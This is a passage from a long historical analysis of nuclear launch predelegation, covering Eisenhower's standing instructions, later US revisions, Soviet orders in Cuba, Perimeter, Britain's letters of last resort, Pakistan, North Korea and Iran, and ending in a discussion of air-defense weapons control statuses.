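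The last row is the hardest to reconcile with that principle. A general under attack in Germany would have decided for himself whether he had time to call Washington, and his weapons would have exploded among German towns. Bundy's summary may also have stated the ban on striking the Soviet Union more firmly than the orders did. The 1958 draft let a commander fire at every part of the attacking force, including parts inside Soviet-bloc territory. Lay pointed out that with long-range weapons this kind of defense might amount to retaliation. Either Eisenhower later removed this permission or Bundy left it out of his summary.

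The drafters also limited how much force a commander could use. *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (Wellerstein, 2020) describes a February 1957 draft that ruled out nuclear weapons in response to a minor attack or an attack on minor American forces. The commander could use only the size and number of weapons he needed, on the military targets he needed to hit, and had to report to the President immediately afterwards. Censors have removed most of the matching passage in the later orders. In the Atlantic commander's order, one surviving line begins "you may not expend nuclear weapons for" and the next begins "Any expenditure of nuclear weapons pursuant to these instructions". Both fit the draft's limits closely, so the limits probably survived, but their final wording is unknown.

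### When silence counted as an attack

Retaliation under these instructions required both a nuclear attack and a failure of communication. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, shows that the Joint Chiefs divided the second condition into two cases. They assumed that the President would know about as much as the Pentagon did about an attack and would order the response himself, unless he and the Pentagon could not communicate. The other case was that the SAC commander could not reach the Joint Chiefs. The passage on what the commander could then do is blacked out, but Bundy's summary makes it clear enough that he could order an attack on the Soviet Union.

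The order to the head of Atlantic Command, which the Office of the Historian has published in part, explained how he should determine whether an attack had occurred if nobody in Washington could tell him. The Joint Chiefs told him to use every available means to find out, and to work out in advance what those means were. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after he had established in this way that communication was impossible.

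Read alone, this passage allowed an admiral to treat silence as proof of a nuclear attack. The part of the order on retaliation applies once an attack "has in fact occurred", as authenticated by a procedure in paragraph 4a(2) of the preceding part. The passage about silence is near the end of that preceding part, in an item lettered "a", and is probably the procedure or its last step. If so, failing to get through by telephone and radio could have been enough to meet Eisenhower's requirement that the admiral know an attack had occurred.

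This reading is uncertain because the five pages before the passage are missing, along with the start of its first sentence. Those pages may have required other signs of an attack, such as reports of explosions. The admiral's headquarters were at Norfolk, Virginia, some 230 km from Washington, and he would probably have had other evidence if a nuclear weapon had destroyed the capital. But the safeguard in the surviving text is a duty to try every line, and if none worked, he could not tell from that alone whether the capital had been bombed or equipment had failed widely.

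It is also unclear whether other commanders had the same clause. The order to SAC refers to authentication procedures that the President had approved, but its surviving text does not describe them. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* contains even less. In the published versions of the three orders, 13 of the 29 pages are missing entirely.

### Taking the authority back

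The SAC commander was supposed to use this authority only until he could communicate with the President or someone empowered to act for the President. The permission then lapsed automatically, so no formal revocation was needed.

The Joint Chiefs also allowed for a change of mind by requiring the Atlantic commander to warn the crews of his retaliatory aircraft that he might recall them before they reached their targets. This gave Washington a few more hours, if someone could reach the aircraft. Ballistic missiles could not be recalled, and the Navy sent its first submarine armed with Polaris missiles on patrol in November 1960, six months after the last dated revision of the instructions.

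Even with bombers, contact would have to be restored at several levels. Suppose a new president reached the SAC commander an hour after the bombers had left. The commander would have to confirm that the caller really was the new president, then reach every bomber through radios and relay stations that the attack might have destroyed. Until he reached them, the bombers would still be acting on a permission that had formally ended.

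The new president might not know that the commander had held this authority. A draft memorandum to the President, from the Johnson Library's collection and posted by the Brennan Center (2022), recommended that he decide which of his successors "need to be informed about the delegation of authority". This suggests that the question was still open. A successor who had never heard of the instructions could hardly have known when they applied or that the commander was bound to hand control back.

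The parts of the standing instructions that are now public contain no expiry date. The instructions stayed in force when Eisenhower left office and would continue unless a new president changed or revoked them.

### Locks, codes and the means to act

In 1959 the United States relied on commanders to obey their instructions, because it had not yet fitted its nuclear weapons with permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent arming. President John F. Kennedy ordered the first links in 1962 for American weapons stationed in NATO countries, where allied troops often operated the aircraft and missiles that would carry them. Later models shut down after several wrong codes.

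If only the President and his staff hold the codes that unlock the weapons, a general with advance permission to fire cannot use his weapons after losing contact with them. Predelegation works only if he can get the codes without Washington's help, but then the locks no longer stop him from firing.

A permissive action link still restrains everyone below a general given advance authority to fire, including a pilot who panics or a soldier who steals a warhead. It would have stopped much of the unauthorized use that worried people in 1959. But it cannot check whether the general has really tried to reach the President, or whether the attack he reports is real.

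### What the allies did not know

Many of the weapons would have been fired from, or exploded over, countries whose governments did not know the instructions existed. Dulles expected the text to leak. He told Eisenhower in June 1958 that allied governments might then try to restrict American nuclear weapons or even expel American forces. Eisenhower thought secrecy would prevent a leak. He said that only six or seven commanders would read the instructions, and that each would have to certify that he had shown them to nobody.

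The two departments agreed that commanders abroad must not violate agreements with the host country, but this protected allies less than it appears to. One paragraph of the original authorization had required the consent of the country whose territory was involved. The 1958 draft replaced that condition with "applicable agreements or understandings, if any", which Lay considered a significant change. If no agreement covered the point, a commander might not need anyone's consent. Eisenhower also had the State Department review existing agreements and revise any that impeded American forces in defending themselves.

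Some host governments had no right to be consulted. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) includes a paper written for Kennedy that separated the governments Washington had to consult about using nuclear weapons from those it believed it could ignore. West German or Japanese officials could not object to a delegation they had never heard of, or point out that its description of an attack was dangerous in their own country.

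The secrecy also hampered review at home. The analysts who wrote top-secret studies of how well American command would survive an attack were best placed to find faults in the instructions, but even they were not free to discuss them.

### What commanders believed they could do

General Curtis LeMay, who ran SAC until 1957, argued in 1950, before Eisenhower's instructions, that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. He later believed that he had that authority in practice. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing aircraft for an attack, he would "knock the shit out of them before they take off the ground".

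The released orders did not allow SAC to bomb aircraft gathering on Soviet airfields, and in 1957 the instructions to SAC did not yet exist. The orders allowed retaliation after a nuclear attack and defense against an attack from the sea that was under way or about to begin. LeMay may have been exaggerating for effect. But he commanded the bombers, and the order that his successor, General Thomas Power, received two years later still depended on the commander's view of whether an attack had begun. Power told Congress that he had "conditional authority" to use nuclear weapons.

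In the Pacific, the concern was that commanders were passing the authority down. Daniel Ellsberg studied nuclear command there for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. In *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), he writes that officers told him around 1960 that Admiral Harry Felt, the head of Pacific Command, had a letter from Eisenhower allowing him to use nuclear weapons if he lost contact with Washington. Contact between Hawaii and Washington failed regularly. The officers also said Felt had given similar authority to subordinates, including the commander of the Seventh Fleet. At an air base in South Korea, Ellsberg met an officer who thought he could launch his nuclear-armed aircraft on his own judgment if he believed they were in danger.

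It is unclear whether Felt broke the rules. The Seventh Fleet was a numbered fleet, so its commander was just senior enough to be covered by the May 1957 authorization. Under Eisenhower's stricter demand of December 1958, Felt would have needed the President's specific approval, and it is not known whether he had it. The officer in Korea was far below any level that Eisenhower had accepted. Ellsberg was reporting conversations from more than fifty years earlier and did not publish the letter, so his account cannot settle how far the practice went. It is consistent with Eisenhower's fears in 1958, which suggest that people in Washington considered sub-delegation a real possibility.

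The written orders are good evidence of what Eisenhower was willing to permit and what limits he wanted. They are weaker evidence of the instructions commanders actually held, because the copies in the Eisenhower Library are incomplete and Burr takes a line across each page as a sign that later versions replaced them. They are weaker still as evidence of what a commander would have done if his telephone had failed and he had received a report of an explosion, because no American commander is known to have faced that decision under these orders.

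### Kennedy, Johnson and the line of succession

On 19 January 1961, the day before the inauguration, Eisenhower and his aide Andrew Goodpaster briefed Kennedy on the emergency papers that would travel with him as president. Goodpaster showed him a book with the instructions and controls for the "existing advance authorizations". On 30 January, Kennedy's adviser Bundy warned him that a subordinate commander facing a large Russian military action could "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative" if he could not reach the President.

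Kennedy did not change the instructions, which remained in force through the Berlin crisis and the Cuban Missile Crisis, when General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, also had authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked western Europe. During the Cuban crisis the Air Force test-fired an intercontinental missile, which the Soviet Union might have mistaken for an attack. Three months later Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told other officials that predelegation was "not in the US interest". He worried that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and thought only the President should decide how to respond.

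In March 1964 McNamara recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions. His reasons are not public, but he may not have found a better answer to the question of who would act if the President were dead.

The officials who ran nuclear policy do not seem to have relied on the usual line of succession if the President could not be reached. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) quotes an aide's notes from Johnson's meeting with the Joint Chiefs on 4 March 1964. Commanders who could not reach the President were to turn to the vice president, and if there was no vice president, "then the power is in McNamara's hands". The vice presidency was vacant at the time, and by law the presidency would have passed to the Speaker of the House, whom the notes leave out.

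This confusion supports Feaver and Geers's case against both succession and devolution. The Speaker had the better legal claim but knew little about the war plans, while McNamara knew the plans but was not next in line for the presidency. Predelegation avoids the choice between them. According to *Authority to order the use of nuclear weapons*, from The President and the Bomb, a president holds his authority over nuclear weapons as commander in chief and may delegate it to subordinate officers. Predelegation would also cover the extreme case in *Presidential Succession and the Authority to Release Nuclear Weapons*, from the same source, where an attack kills or disables the President and all seventeen of his successors and no one knows who could order a response.

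But the advantage lasts only as long as the president understands what he has approved. Feaver and Geers warn that political leaders and officers can come to understand a policy differently, and that the difference may appear only in a crisis. Johnson's case is worrying in this respect. When Barry Goldwater, his Republican opponent in 1964, said that commanders already had some authority over nuclear weapons, Johnson publicly denied it, about six months after approving the instructions. Bundy advised him to make a statement in case Eisenhower accused him of deception, but Johnson never corrected the record.

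### The Furtherance changes of 1968

By 1964 the instructions had a codename, "Furtherance". On 14 October 1968, during a day of meetings about Vietnam, Secretary of Defense Clark Clifford asked Johnson to change them. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the Meeting* (1968), record three proposals:

1. Under the old orders, an attack on the United States would bring a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. Commanders would now respond against one or the other, and could limit the response if the attack was small or accidental.
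2. Commanders would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons instead of nuclear ones.
3. The instructions would consist of two documents instead of one. Burr explains that the second was a summary of agreements with allies about nuclear weapons.

Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy as national security adviser, said, "This was dangerous." The military chiefs at the meeting agreed to the changes, and Johnson approved them the next day.

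The first integrated American war plan, completed in 1960, called for one massive attack on the whole communist bloc. Burr cites an estimate that it would have killed 104 million people in China. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, objected that attacking China would be unfair if it had done nothing. The next version of the plan allowed a president to spare a particular country. But the commanders who would act if the President was dead apparently had no explicit instruction to spare China until 1968, about five years after presidents gained that option.

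In his 1964 summary, Bundy had mentioned a strategic attack on the Soviet Union but did not mention China. He may have been simplifying, or he may not have known. Either way, Johnson had kept the instructions in force based on a description that omitted the rule his advisers later found most urgent to change.

Burr concludes that before 1968 even a conventional attack would have led to a full nuclear strike on both countries. The notes do not quite establish this, because the full response and the nuclear response to a conventional attack appear in them as separate matters. Under Bundy's outline, a commander whose forces were attacked abroad could fire only at the attackers, not at the Soviet Union. Even on that narrower reading, the orders were dangerous, because a conventional war in Germany could have become nuclear without any decision by a president.

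Burr also sees the second change as a step towards a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. That is true only for commanders acting alone, because Johnson and later presidents could still choose to use them first, and NATO continued to allow for it.

After Johnson's decision, the Pentagon wrote new orders for each commander. The orders for the heads of the air-defense, strategic, Pacific and European commands included arrangements for passing on their "personal authority" if they were unavailable, so by then, at least, the government had regulated one kind of sub-delegation in writing. The names or posts of those next in line are still secret.

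### What is known since 1968

The record is sparse after this. Johnson's staff left the Furtherance file for Henry Kissinger, the next national security adviser, but the available papers do not show whether he and President Richard Nixon changed anything.

Feaver and Geers cite a report that in 1976 the government planned to revoke some or all of the permissions dating from the 1950s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, concluded that predelegation continued at least until the late 1980s. Both accounts could be true if the 1976 revocation applied mainly to air defense, where advance authority is believed to have ended at about that time. No released order confirms either account.

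In March 1998, when the first documents came out, the Clinton White House refused to comment. *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*, in the Los Angeles Times, cited unnamed sources who said some elements of predelegation still existed. Three years later, the Pentagon's representative on the appeals panel apparently opposed releasing the rest of Eisenhower's instructions because parts of them related to war plans still in effect. The objection could mean that those plans kept some of the old permission, or only some wording about targets or procedures.

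Alternatively, the government may have come to rely on keeping a successor alive. From the Carter and Reagan years onward, it developed elaborate "continuity of government" plans to do this, and Burr wrote in 2012 that they might have replaced predelegation. *US Strategic Command on Nuclear Weapons & Laws of Armed Conflict* (Hayes, 2026) describes a December 2017 email from US Strategic Command, SAC's successor in nuclear matters, as tracing authority over nuclear weapons to the laws on who may exercise the powers of the presidency. The email is consistent with Burr's suggestion, but it is weak evidence that no secret delegation exists, because officials would be unlikely to release an email that described one.

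## Advance launch authority outside the United States

Eisenhower gave a few generals standing written permission to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him. Other nuclear states also worried about losing contact, but most dealt with it differently. In 1962 the Soviet defense ministry drafted a similar order for its commander in Cuba, then forbade him to use nuclear weapons on his own. In the 1980s Soviet engineers built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for retaliating after an attack had killed the leadership. British prime ministers write sealed letters to submarine captains. Pakistan insists that its top leaders keep control, and North Korea has written the threat of an automatic strike into law.

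The evidence is strongest for Cuba, where historians have the Soviet orders and cables. Most of what is known about Perimeter comes from a few veterans who talked to journalists and researchers after the Cold War. British officials acknowledge the letters, but no prime minister's letter has become public. Outsiders cannot check the assurances of Pakistan's generals. North Korea publishes its laws but not its launch procedures.

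### Cuba, 1962: Moscow takes back its general's discretion

General Issa Pliyev commanded almost 43,000 Soviet troops in Cuba in October 1962. Besides the medium-range missiles that set off the crisis, they had 98 tactical nuclear weapons, according to the National Security Archive (2013): 80 warheads for FKR cruise missiles with a range of 180 km, 12 for short-range Luna rockets, and six bombs for Il-28 aircraft. American officials learned of the tactical weapons only in 1992, at a conference in Havana.

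Two orders dated 8 September 1962 dealt with Pliyev's authority to use the weapons if the Americans landed, but the defense minister, Rodion Malinovsky, signed only one. The signed order, *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces* (1962), reserved the decision to go into combat for the Soviet government. The missiles aimed at American cities were to fire only "upon signal from Moscow", and the cruise-missile regiment near the US base at Guantánamo only on a signal from the General Staff. Pliyev himself could send the air defenses into action. The order also attached Luna battalions to three infantry regiments without specifying who could fire the Lunas, and it set no separate signal for the other cruise-missile regiment, which was to fire on the coast. Strictly speaking, the government's right to decide on combat covered these weapons too, but a commander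 who wanted to use his own judgment could have found room for it in these omissions.

The unsigned order would have filled this gap by letting local commanders use tactical nuclear weapons against an American attack if they could not reach Moscow. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, reports a further condition, that all other means of defense had proved insufficient.

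General Anatoly Gribkov, one of the operation's planners, presented the draft at the Havana conference. He said Malinovsky had given commanders the same permission orally before they left for Cuba, and other Soviet veterans agreed. Kramer concludes that Pliyev never had this authority during the crisis. The National Security Archive leans toward the veterans' account and thinks Soviet troops would almost certainly have fired tactical nuclear weapons in their first salvo against a landing.

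An unsigned draft is poor evidence that anyone gave the permission, and thirty-year-old recollections are not much better. But Malinovsky may have told Pliyev, an old friend, something he was unwilling or unable to put in writing. An oral permission would have been more dangerous than the written one, because nobody could have checked later whether it required Pliyev to run out of other weapons first.

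The cables are more reliable evidence. On the night of 22 October, with Kennedy about to speak on television, the Soviet leaders met in Moscow and considered letting Pliyev use tactical nuclear weapons against an airborne landing while holding back the strategic missiles. Malinovsky urged them to wait, fearing it would give the Americans grounds to use nuclear weapons themselves. The order sent at 23:30 was stricter than that proposal. In *Telegram TROSTNIK (REED—USSR Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, Malinovsky (1962) told Pliyev to prepare to repel a landing with all his forces except Statsenko's weapons and "all Beloborodov's cargo". (Trostnik and Pavlov were code names for the minister and Pliyev.) Igor Statsenko commanded the strategic missiles and Nikolai Beloborodov looked after the warheads, so the exception covered every nuclear weapon on the island. The next day Malinovsky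 ordered Pliyev to set up two-way radio links with Moscow and keep a receiver on around the clock.

According to Kramer, Pliyev reported on 26 October that he had decided to move warheads closer to their missiles. He asked Moscow to approve the move and to let him order tactical missiles prepared for launch if the Americans invaded. Moscow refused both requests. In *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, sent the following afternoon, Malinovsky (1962) wrote, "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow. He applied the ban to missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas and aircraft, and told Pliyev to confirm receipt. The cable carries the reference number of an earlier message, which fits Kramer's account of a request and a refusal.

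Pliyev had an order to leave the nuclear weapons out of his defense, and on 26 October he asked, once, whether that could change. In the texts released since Kramer wrote, the categorical ban dates from the next day, and the cable of 25 October concerns warheads aboard a ship. Kramer mistakenly places two "categorical" bans on 22 and 25 October, which makes it look as if Pliyev pressed for nuclear authority after Moscow had twice refused it.

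If Malinovsky had given oral permission, he withdrew it by radio within five days. Otherwise, a question left open by his signed order was settled in the cables. The ban of 27 October also made no exception for lost contact, which closed the loophole in the draft. If Pliyev had lost radio contact that evening, he would have had to hold fire, whereas the American admiral at Norfolk, on one reading of his orders, could have treated lost contact as proof of a nuclear attack.

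The withdrawal depended on obedience. Kramer found that the weapons in Cuba had no technical locks. The National Security Archive believes that commanders needed codes from Moscow for the strategic missiles, but agrees that they were physically able to fire the tactical ones. Pliyev's troops stored the warheads apart from the missiles, which gave some protection because he would have needed men all along the chain of command to bring the two together. But on 27 October, while Moscow was relying on a rule to restrain its nuclear forces in Cuba, Soviet crews broke a rule about conventional missiles. They shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane, although according to Kramer they were allowed to fire only at aircraft that were attacking. Malinovsky reproached Pliyev for being "too hasty".

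The Soviet government ended the risk by withdrawing the tactical warheads from Cuba. In early November it still planned to leave them there under Pliyev's control. Then Fidel Castro ordered his gunners to shoot at low-flying American aircraft and told his representative at the United Nations that Cuba should keep the warheads. Anastas Mikoyan, the Soviet envoy in Havana, concluded that Castro's conduct made it too dangerous to leave them there. The last warheads left Cuba on 1 December.

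### Perimeter

Kramer argues that the crisis made Soviet leaders more determined to keep nuclear decisions in Moscow and to enforce this with technical devices as well as rules. But concentrating authority in one city gives an enemy more reason to destroy that city. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, also known as "Dead Hand", to address this risk. Engineers tested it in 1984, and it entered service the next year.

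Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system, is the main witness. West Hawaii Today (2012), in a profile of him, calls it "partially automatic" and describes its purpose as launching Soviet intercontinental missiles if a nuclear attack decapitated the Kremlin. Nicholas Thompson interviewed Yarynich for a 2009 article in *Wired*, which gave the sequence as follows:

1. In a crisis, a high official switches the system on. Until then it is semi-dormant.
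2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, such as ground tremors, radiation and changes in air pressure.
3. If they find such signs, the system checks its links to the General Staff. If the links work, and some period passes (probably 15 minutes to an hour) without signs of further attack, the system assumes that someone is still alive to give orders and shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, authority to launch passes to the people on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing every level of command above them.
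5. If they act, rockets fly over the country and transmit launch orders by radio to the surviving missiles.

IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation repeat parts of this account, but both rely on Thompson's article and so do not independently confirm it. The Center describes the last step as a single man with a launch button, while other accounts describe several duty officers.

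A fully automatic version of Perimeter would have fired without the crew. Viktor Surikov, a Soviet missile designer, told an American interviewer in the early 1990s that engineers had designed such a version and that the General Staff had rejected it. His account agrees with Yarynich's, and the evidence favors a human making the final decision. The nickname "Dead Hand" fits the rejected design better than the one that entered service.

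No public document settles whether the crew was ordered to launch whenever the system gave them authority or could decide for themselves. In Thompson's sequence, the system has already determined whether nuclear weapons have exploded and whether the leadership is silent, and the officers cannot see outside or telephone anyone who could contradict it. If they were under orders to launch, their presence guarded against little more than a faulty circuit. Real discretion would have given a few mid-ranking officers more power than any American general held under Eisenhower's instructions.

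Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely. A Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning of attack could switch the system on and wait, instead of having to choose within minutes between firing and losing the chance to retaliate. If the warning was false, there would be no explosions and he could switch the system off again. The argument holds for false alarms like the American ones of 1979 and 1980, which would not have set off the sensors because they responded to explosions. It is weaker if a single explosion, perhaps an accident or a terrorist bomb, had cut the lines to Moscow during a crisis.

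Perimeter differs from the American instructions mainly in when a leader gives permission. Eisenhower's generals held permission for years, through quiet times as well as crises. The people in the Perimeter bunker had no permission until a leader turned the system on, and he could withdraw it while he was alive and in contact. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, told a Russian newspaper that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. He did not describe how it now worked.

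### Britain's letters

Each new British prime minister writes a letter by hand to the captain of each of the country's four ballistic-missile submarines. The captain keeps the letter in a safe on board and may open it only after a series of checks convinces him that Britain no longer has a functioning government. The historian Peter Hennessy, who interviewed many of the people involved, reported that one check is whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread.

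Hennessy described four instructions a prime minister might choose: retaliate, do not retaliate, use your own judgment, or place yourself under an ally's command. Only the third is predelegation in the full sense. Under the first two, the prime minister has already decided whether to retaliate. The captain carries out that decision after the prime minister's death and has to judge only whether Britain has been destroyed.

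This arrangement keeps the choice with an elected politician without any loss of speed. A submarine at sea should survive an attack on London, so its captain can listen for days before opening the safe. The weakness is that the prime minister writes the letter in his first days in office, knowing nothing about the war in which it would be used. The captain may open it years later, after an attack by a country the prime minister did not have in mind. British submarines also need no code from London to fire. The Royal Navy relies on procedures that require several crew members to act together, and on the crew's discipline in following them.

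Britain's earlier arrangements for its nuclear bombers separated the two motives for advance permission unusually clearly: short warning of an attack and the possible loss of the government. In the early 1960s the country expected about four minutes' warning of a missile attack. On warning alone, the head of Bomber Command could order his aircraft into the air to protect them from missiles aimed at their bases, but they had to turn back at a set point unless they received an order to attack. He could order retaliation himself only if nuclear weapons had hit Britain and he could reach nobody in the government. The directive that gave him this authority is now in the British archives, so the bomber arrangements are better documented than the letters that replaced them.

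### Pakistan: losing the weapon before the leader

In April 2011 Pakistan first tested Nasr, a truck-launched missile with an announced range of 60 km. It is meant to stop Indian tanks that have crossed the border. Pakistani officials say the National Command Authority, a committee of political and military leaders, must approve any use of nuclear weapons. General Khalid Kidwai, who for many years ran the staff that manages the arsenal, has said this includes short-range weapons.

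Skeptics doubt that the policy could survive a war. A weapon with this range has to be close to the fighting, where the enemy can bomb it, capture it or jam its radio. An armored column advancing at 15 km/h would cross the weapon's full 60 km range in four hours. If the warheads stay in the rear until the committee decides, they may arrive too late. If they go forward early, with any codes they need, a battery commander will have the means to fire as his position collapses. On this argument, Pakistan will have to delegate launch authority, whatever its peacetime policy is.

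That conclusion is too strong. Four hours is enough time for a telephone call, and mobile launchers can retreat. The committee could also approve one strike in one area for a limited period while keeping general authority to itself. But the skeptics have identified a real pressure to delegate in advance, distinct from short warning or the killing of leaders. Even if everyone in Islamabad is alive and in contact, the battery commander may expect to lose his weapon before they answer. Nobody outside the Pakistani government knows whether its war plans provide for this. The public evidence consists of official denials and inferences from the weapon's range.

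### North Korea: what the 2022 law and the 2026 constitution provide

In September 2022, North Korea passed a law on the use of its nuclear weapons. It gives sole command to Kim Jong Un, who appoints a nuclear command to assist him. Under Article 3, if an attack by hostile forces threatens this command system, "a nuclear strike must be carried out automatically and immediately", according to the translation in Bulin's *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike*.

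The trigger is broad. A command system under threat may still be working, and Kim may still be able to give orders. The attack also does not have to be nuclear, so a conventional missile aimed at a headquarters might be enough. By contrast, Eisenhower allowed a general to retaliate only after a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred, and Perimeter's sensors were designed to detect explosions.

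The word "automatically" in North Korea's law may refer to people rather than a machine. The law ties the strike to a plan decided in advance, which suggests that officers would launch without waiting for another order. No public evidence shows that North Korea has anything like the Soviet sensors and command rockets. If it has none, the clause predelegates launch authority, in very broad terms, to people whose names and ranks are secret.

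In March 2026 the North Korean parliament amended the constitution. According to Bulin, Article 89 now allows Kim to delegate the use of nuclear weapons to the nuclear command. It does not require him to, and whether he has done so is unknown. ARY News' *North Korea amends law to launch Nukes if Leader attacked* (2026), an agency report from May, says that the constitution now requires an automatic launch if Kim is killed or incapacitated, but the clause it cites is Article 3 of the nuclear law.

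North Korea put the full text of its revised constitution online in November. Reddy (2026), in *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*, found that the text matched earlier reports of the changes. Cole (2026), in *North Korea drops new constitution*, lists Kim's stronger authority over the nuclear forces among the main changes. An explicit right to delegate can strengthen a dictator's control because it makes clear that anyone else who holds the authority received it from him.

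Bulin thinks the amendment was probably a response to the American seizure of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January and the killing of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February. The amendment came 23 days after Khamenei's death, so a connection is possible. Neither event can explain the automatic clause, which was already more than three years old. South Korea's plans are a better explanation, because its military had talked openly since 2016 about striking the North's leadership in a war.

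### Iran after 28 February 2026

Iran has no nuclear weapons, but it had a large force of conventional missiles when it lost its top leaders in 2026. The war opened with the strike that killed Khamenei, and by the next day Iran had also announced the deaths of its chief of staff, its defense minister and the head of the Revolutionary Guard, which controls the missiles. The New Indian Express' *Iran's chief of army staff and defense minister killed in airstrike* reports that Iran fired at Israel and the Gulf states that same day.

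The events do not show whether the missile crews were following instructions written for this situation or new orders. Enough senior officers may have survived to give new orders, and a day is plenty of time to do so.

The events of March are more informative. President Masoud Pezeshkian apologized to neighboring countries for the attacks, suggested that miscommunication in the ranks was to blame, and announced that the interim leadership council had decided to stop the attacks unless an attack on Iran came from those countries. Stephen N R reports in *Iran apologises for strikes on Gulf states, but attacks continue* that missiles and drones were heading for several Gulf states the same day. Units may have been acting on old instructions, the council's order may have reached them slowly, or the Guard, which had answered to Khamenei alone, may have refused to take orders from a committee.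 Khamenei's son and successor, Mojtaba, later told the forces to respond at once to any enemy threat, according to 24 Chasa's *Моджтаба Хаменей*, a Bulgarian news report, but that order does not show who has the authority to decide to fire.

### Fear of decapitation and lack of time

Most of these arrangements would not save any time. The table compares how long the person with the authority could safely wait. The times for Cuba and Pakistan are rough estimates.

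| Arrangement | What must happen first | How long the holder can wait |
|---|---|---|
| Draft order for Cuba | American attack and no contact with Moscow | Hours, while his forces hold out |
| Perimeter | Activation, nuclear explosions, dead links | Unknown: the crew's orders are not public |
| British bombers | Nuclear attack on Britain and no contact with the government | As long as the bombers can stay in the air |
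| British submarines | Evidence that the government is gone | Days or longer |
| Pakistan's Nasr, if delegated | Unknown | Hours, until the enemy arrives |
| North Korean law | Threat to the command system | No time: the strike is to be immediate |

A government that fears for its leaders' lives needs to be able to retaliate after they are dead. Because this retaliation can come late, the government can require many checks before anyone fires. Unlike a ship's captain facing a fast missile, a British submarine captain loses very little by listening to the radio for another day. A credible ability to retaliate late can even reduce the pressure on a leader to decide quickly, as Yarynich claimed Perimeter did.

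The submarine captain and the bunker crew, like Eisenhower's generals, would have to decide what a loss of contact with their government meant, and a government that cannot reach its forces cannot withdraw the authority it gave them. Malinovsky could restrain Pliyev because both men were alive and could communicate by radio. In Iran, a council whose authority to command was doubtful announced a halt, but the attacks continued.

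The North Korean law was apparently motivated by fear of decapitation, yet it demands the haste of a ship's defense. It therefore gives up the one advantage of preparing for a leader's death, which is that whoever has to act afterwards has time to make sure first.

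## Air-defense rules and the design of automatic modes

An air-defense crew's permission to fire depends on a weapons status that headquarters can change by radio in seconds. The status sets how sure a battery commander must be of a target before firing, whereas Eisenhower's generals held documents whose conditions might never arise. Automatic modes operate within this system, but they replace the human decision about each aircraft that the system was written to govern.

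### Weapons free, tight and hold

American and NATO forces define the three weapons control statuses in nearly the same words.

| Status | What the crew may fire at |
|---|---|
| Free | Anything it has not positively identified as friendly |
| Tight | Only what it has identified as hostile under the rules in force |
| Hold | Nothing, except in self-defense or on a formal order |

The practical difference between weapons free and weapons tight is that only weapons free allows firing on an unidentified aircraft.

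In an American-led campaign the area air defense commander, usually a senior air force officer, sets the status on behalf of the overall commander. He may let regional commanders set it for their own areas. A lower commander can normally make the status stricter for his own units, but he needs permission to loosen it.

A headquarters can also set a different status for each kind of target. A battery may be at "weapons free" for ballistic missiles and "weapons tight" for aircraft at the same time. This makes sense because a ballistic missile falling toward an allied base is very unlikely to be friendly.

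A crew's permission to fire depends on the method of control as well as the weapons control status. Under centralized control, the crew must get approval from a higher headquarters for each engagement, even when the status is "weapons free." Under decentralized control, the crew fires on its own judgment within the status, and the headquarters watches and steps in to prevent a mistake or to stop two batteries from shooting at the same aircraft.

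The decision to fire then depends on what counts as identified. One method is for the battery to send an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, to which a friendly military aircraft sends back a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is little evidence that it is hostile, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with yesterday's code, and a civil airliner has no military code to send.

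The other method is procedural. Planners publish an airspace order that sets corridors, altitudes, speeds and times for friendly aircraft, and an aircraft that keeps to them is more likely to be treated as friendly. A corridor protects a pilot only if he flies in it and the battery has the current version of the order. Patriot's software combines the two kinds of evidence by scoring each track. An IFF reply or a position inside a corridor counts in the track's favor, flight through a prohibited zone counts against it, and the total determines the label on the operator's screen.

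American rules of engagement let a commander defend his unit against a hostile act or a clear sign of hostile intent under any status, even weapons hold, the strictest. A missile that homes on radar signals is an attack on the battery itself, so a crew that believes it sees one may fire. Weapons hold therefore does not protect a friendly aircraft that the crew mistakes for such a missile.

### One unknown track

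Suppose a Patriot battery picks up an aircraft 60 km away, flying straight toward it at 230 m/s (about 450 knots). The aircraft does not answer the IFF challenge and is outside every corridor. Nobody has declared it hostile. It will be overhead in about four minutes and twenty seconds.

Under weapons free with decentralized control, the crew may fire as soon as it has made the required attempt to identify the aircraft. Under weapons tight or weapons hold, it has to wait. Meanwhile, it can ask its headquarters whether a radar plane or another battery has identified the aircraft, and a nearby fighter may have time to look.

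When an aircraft is 40 km away and headquarters declares it hostile, a crew under weapons tight may shoot on that declaration alone, but a crew under weapons hold still needs an order to engage.

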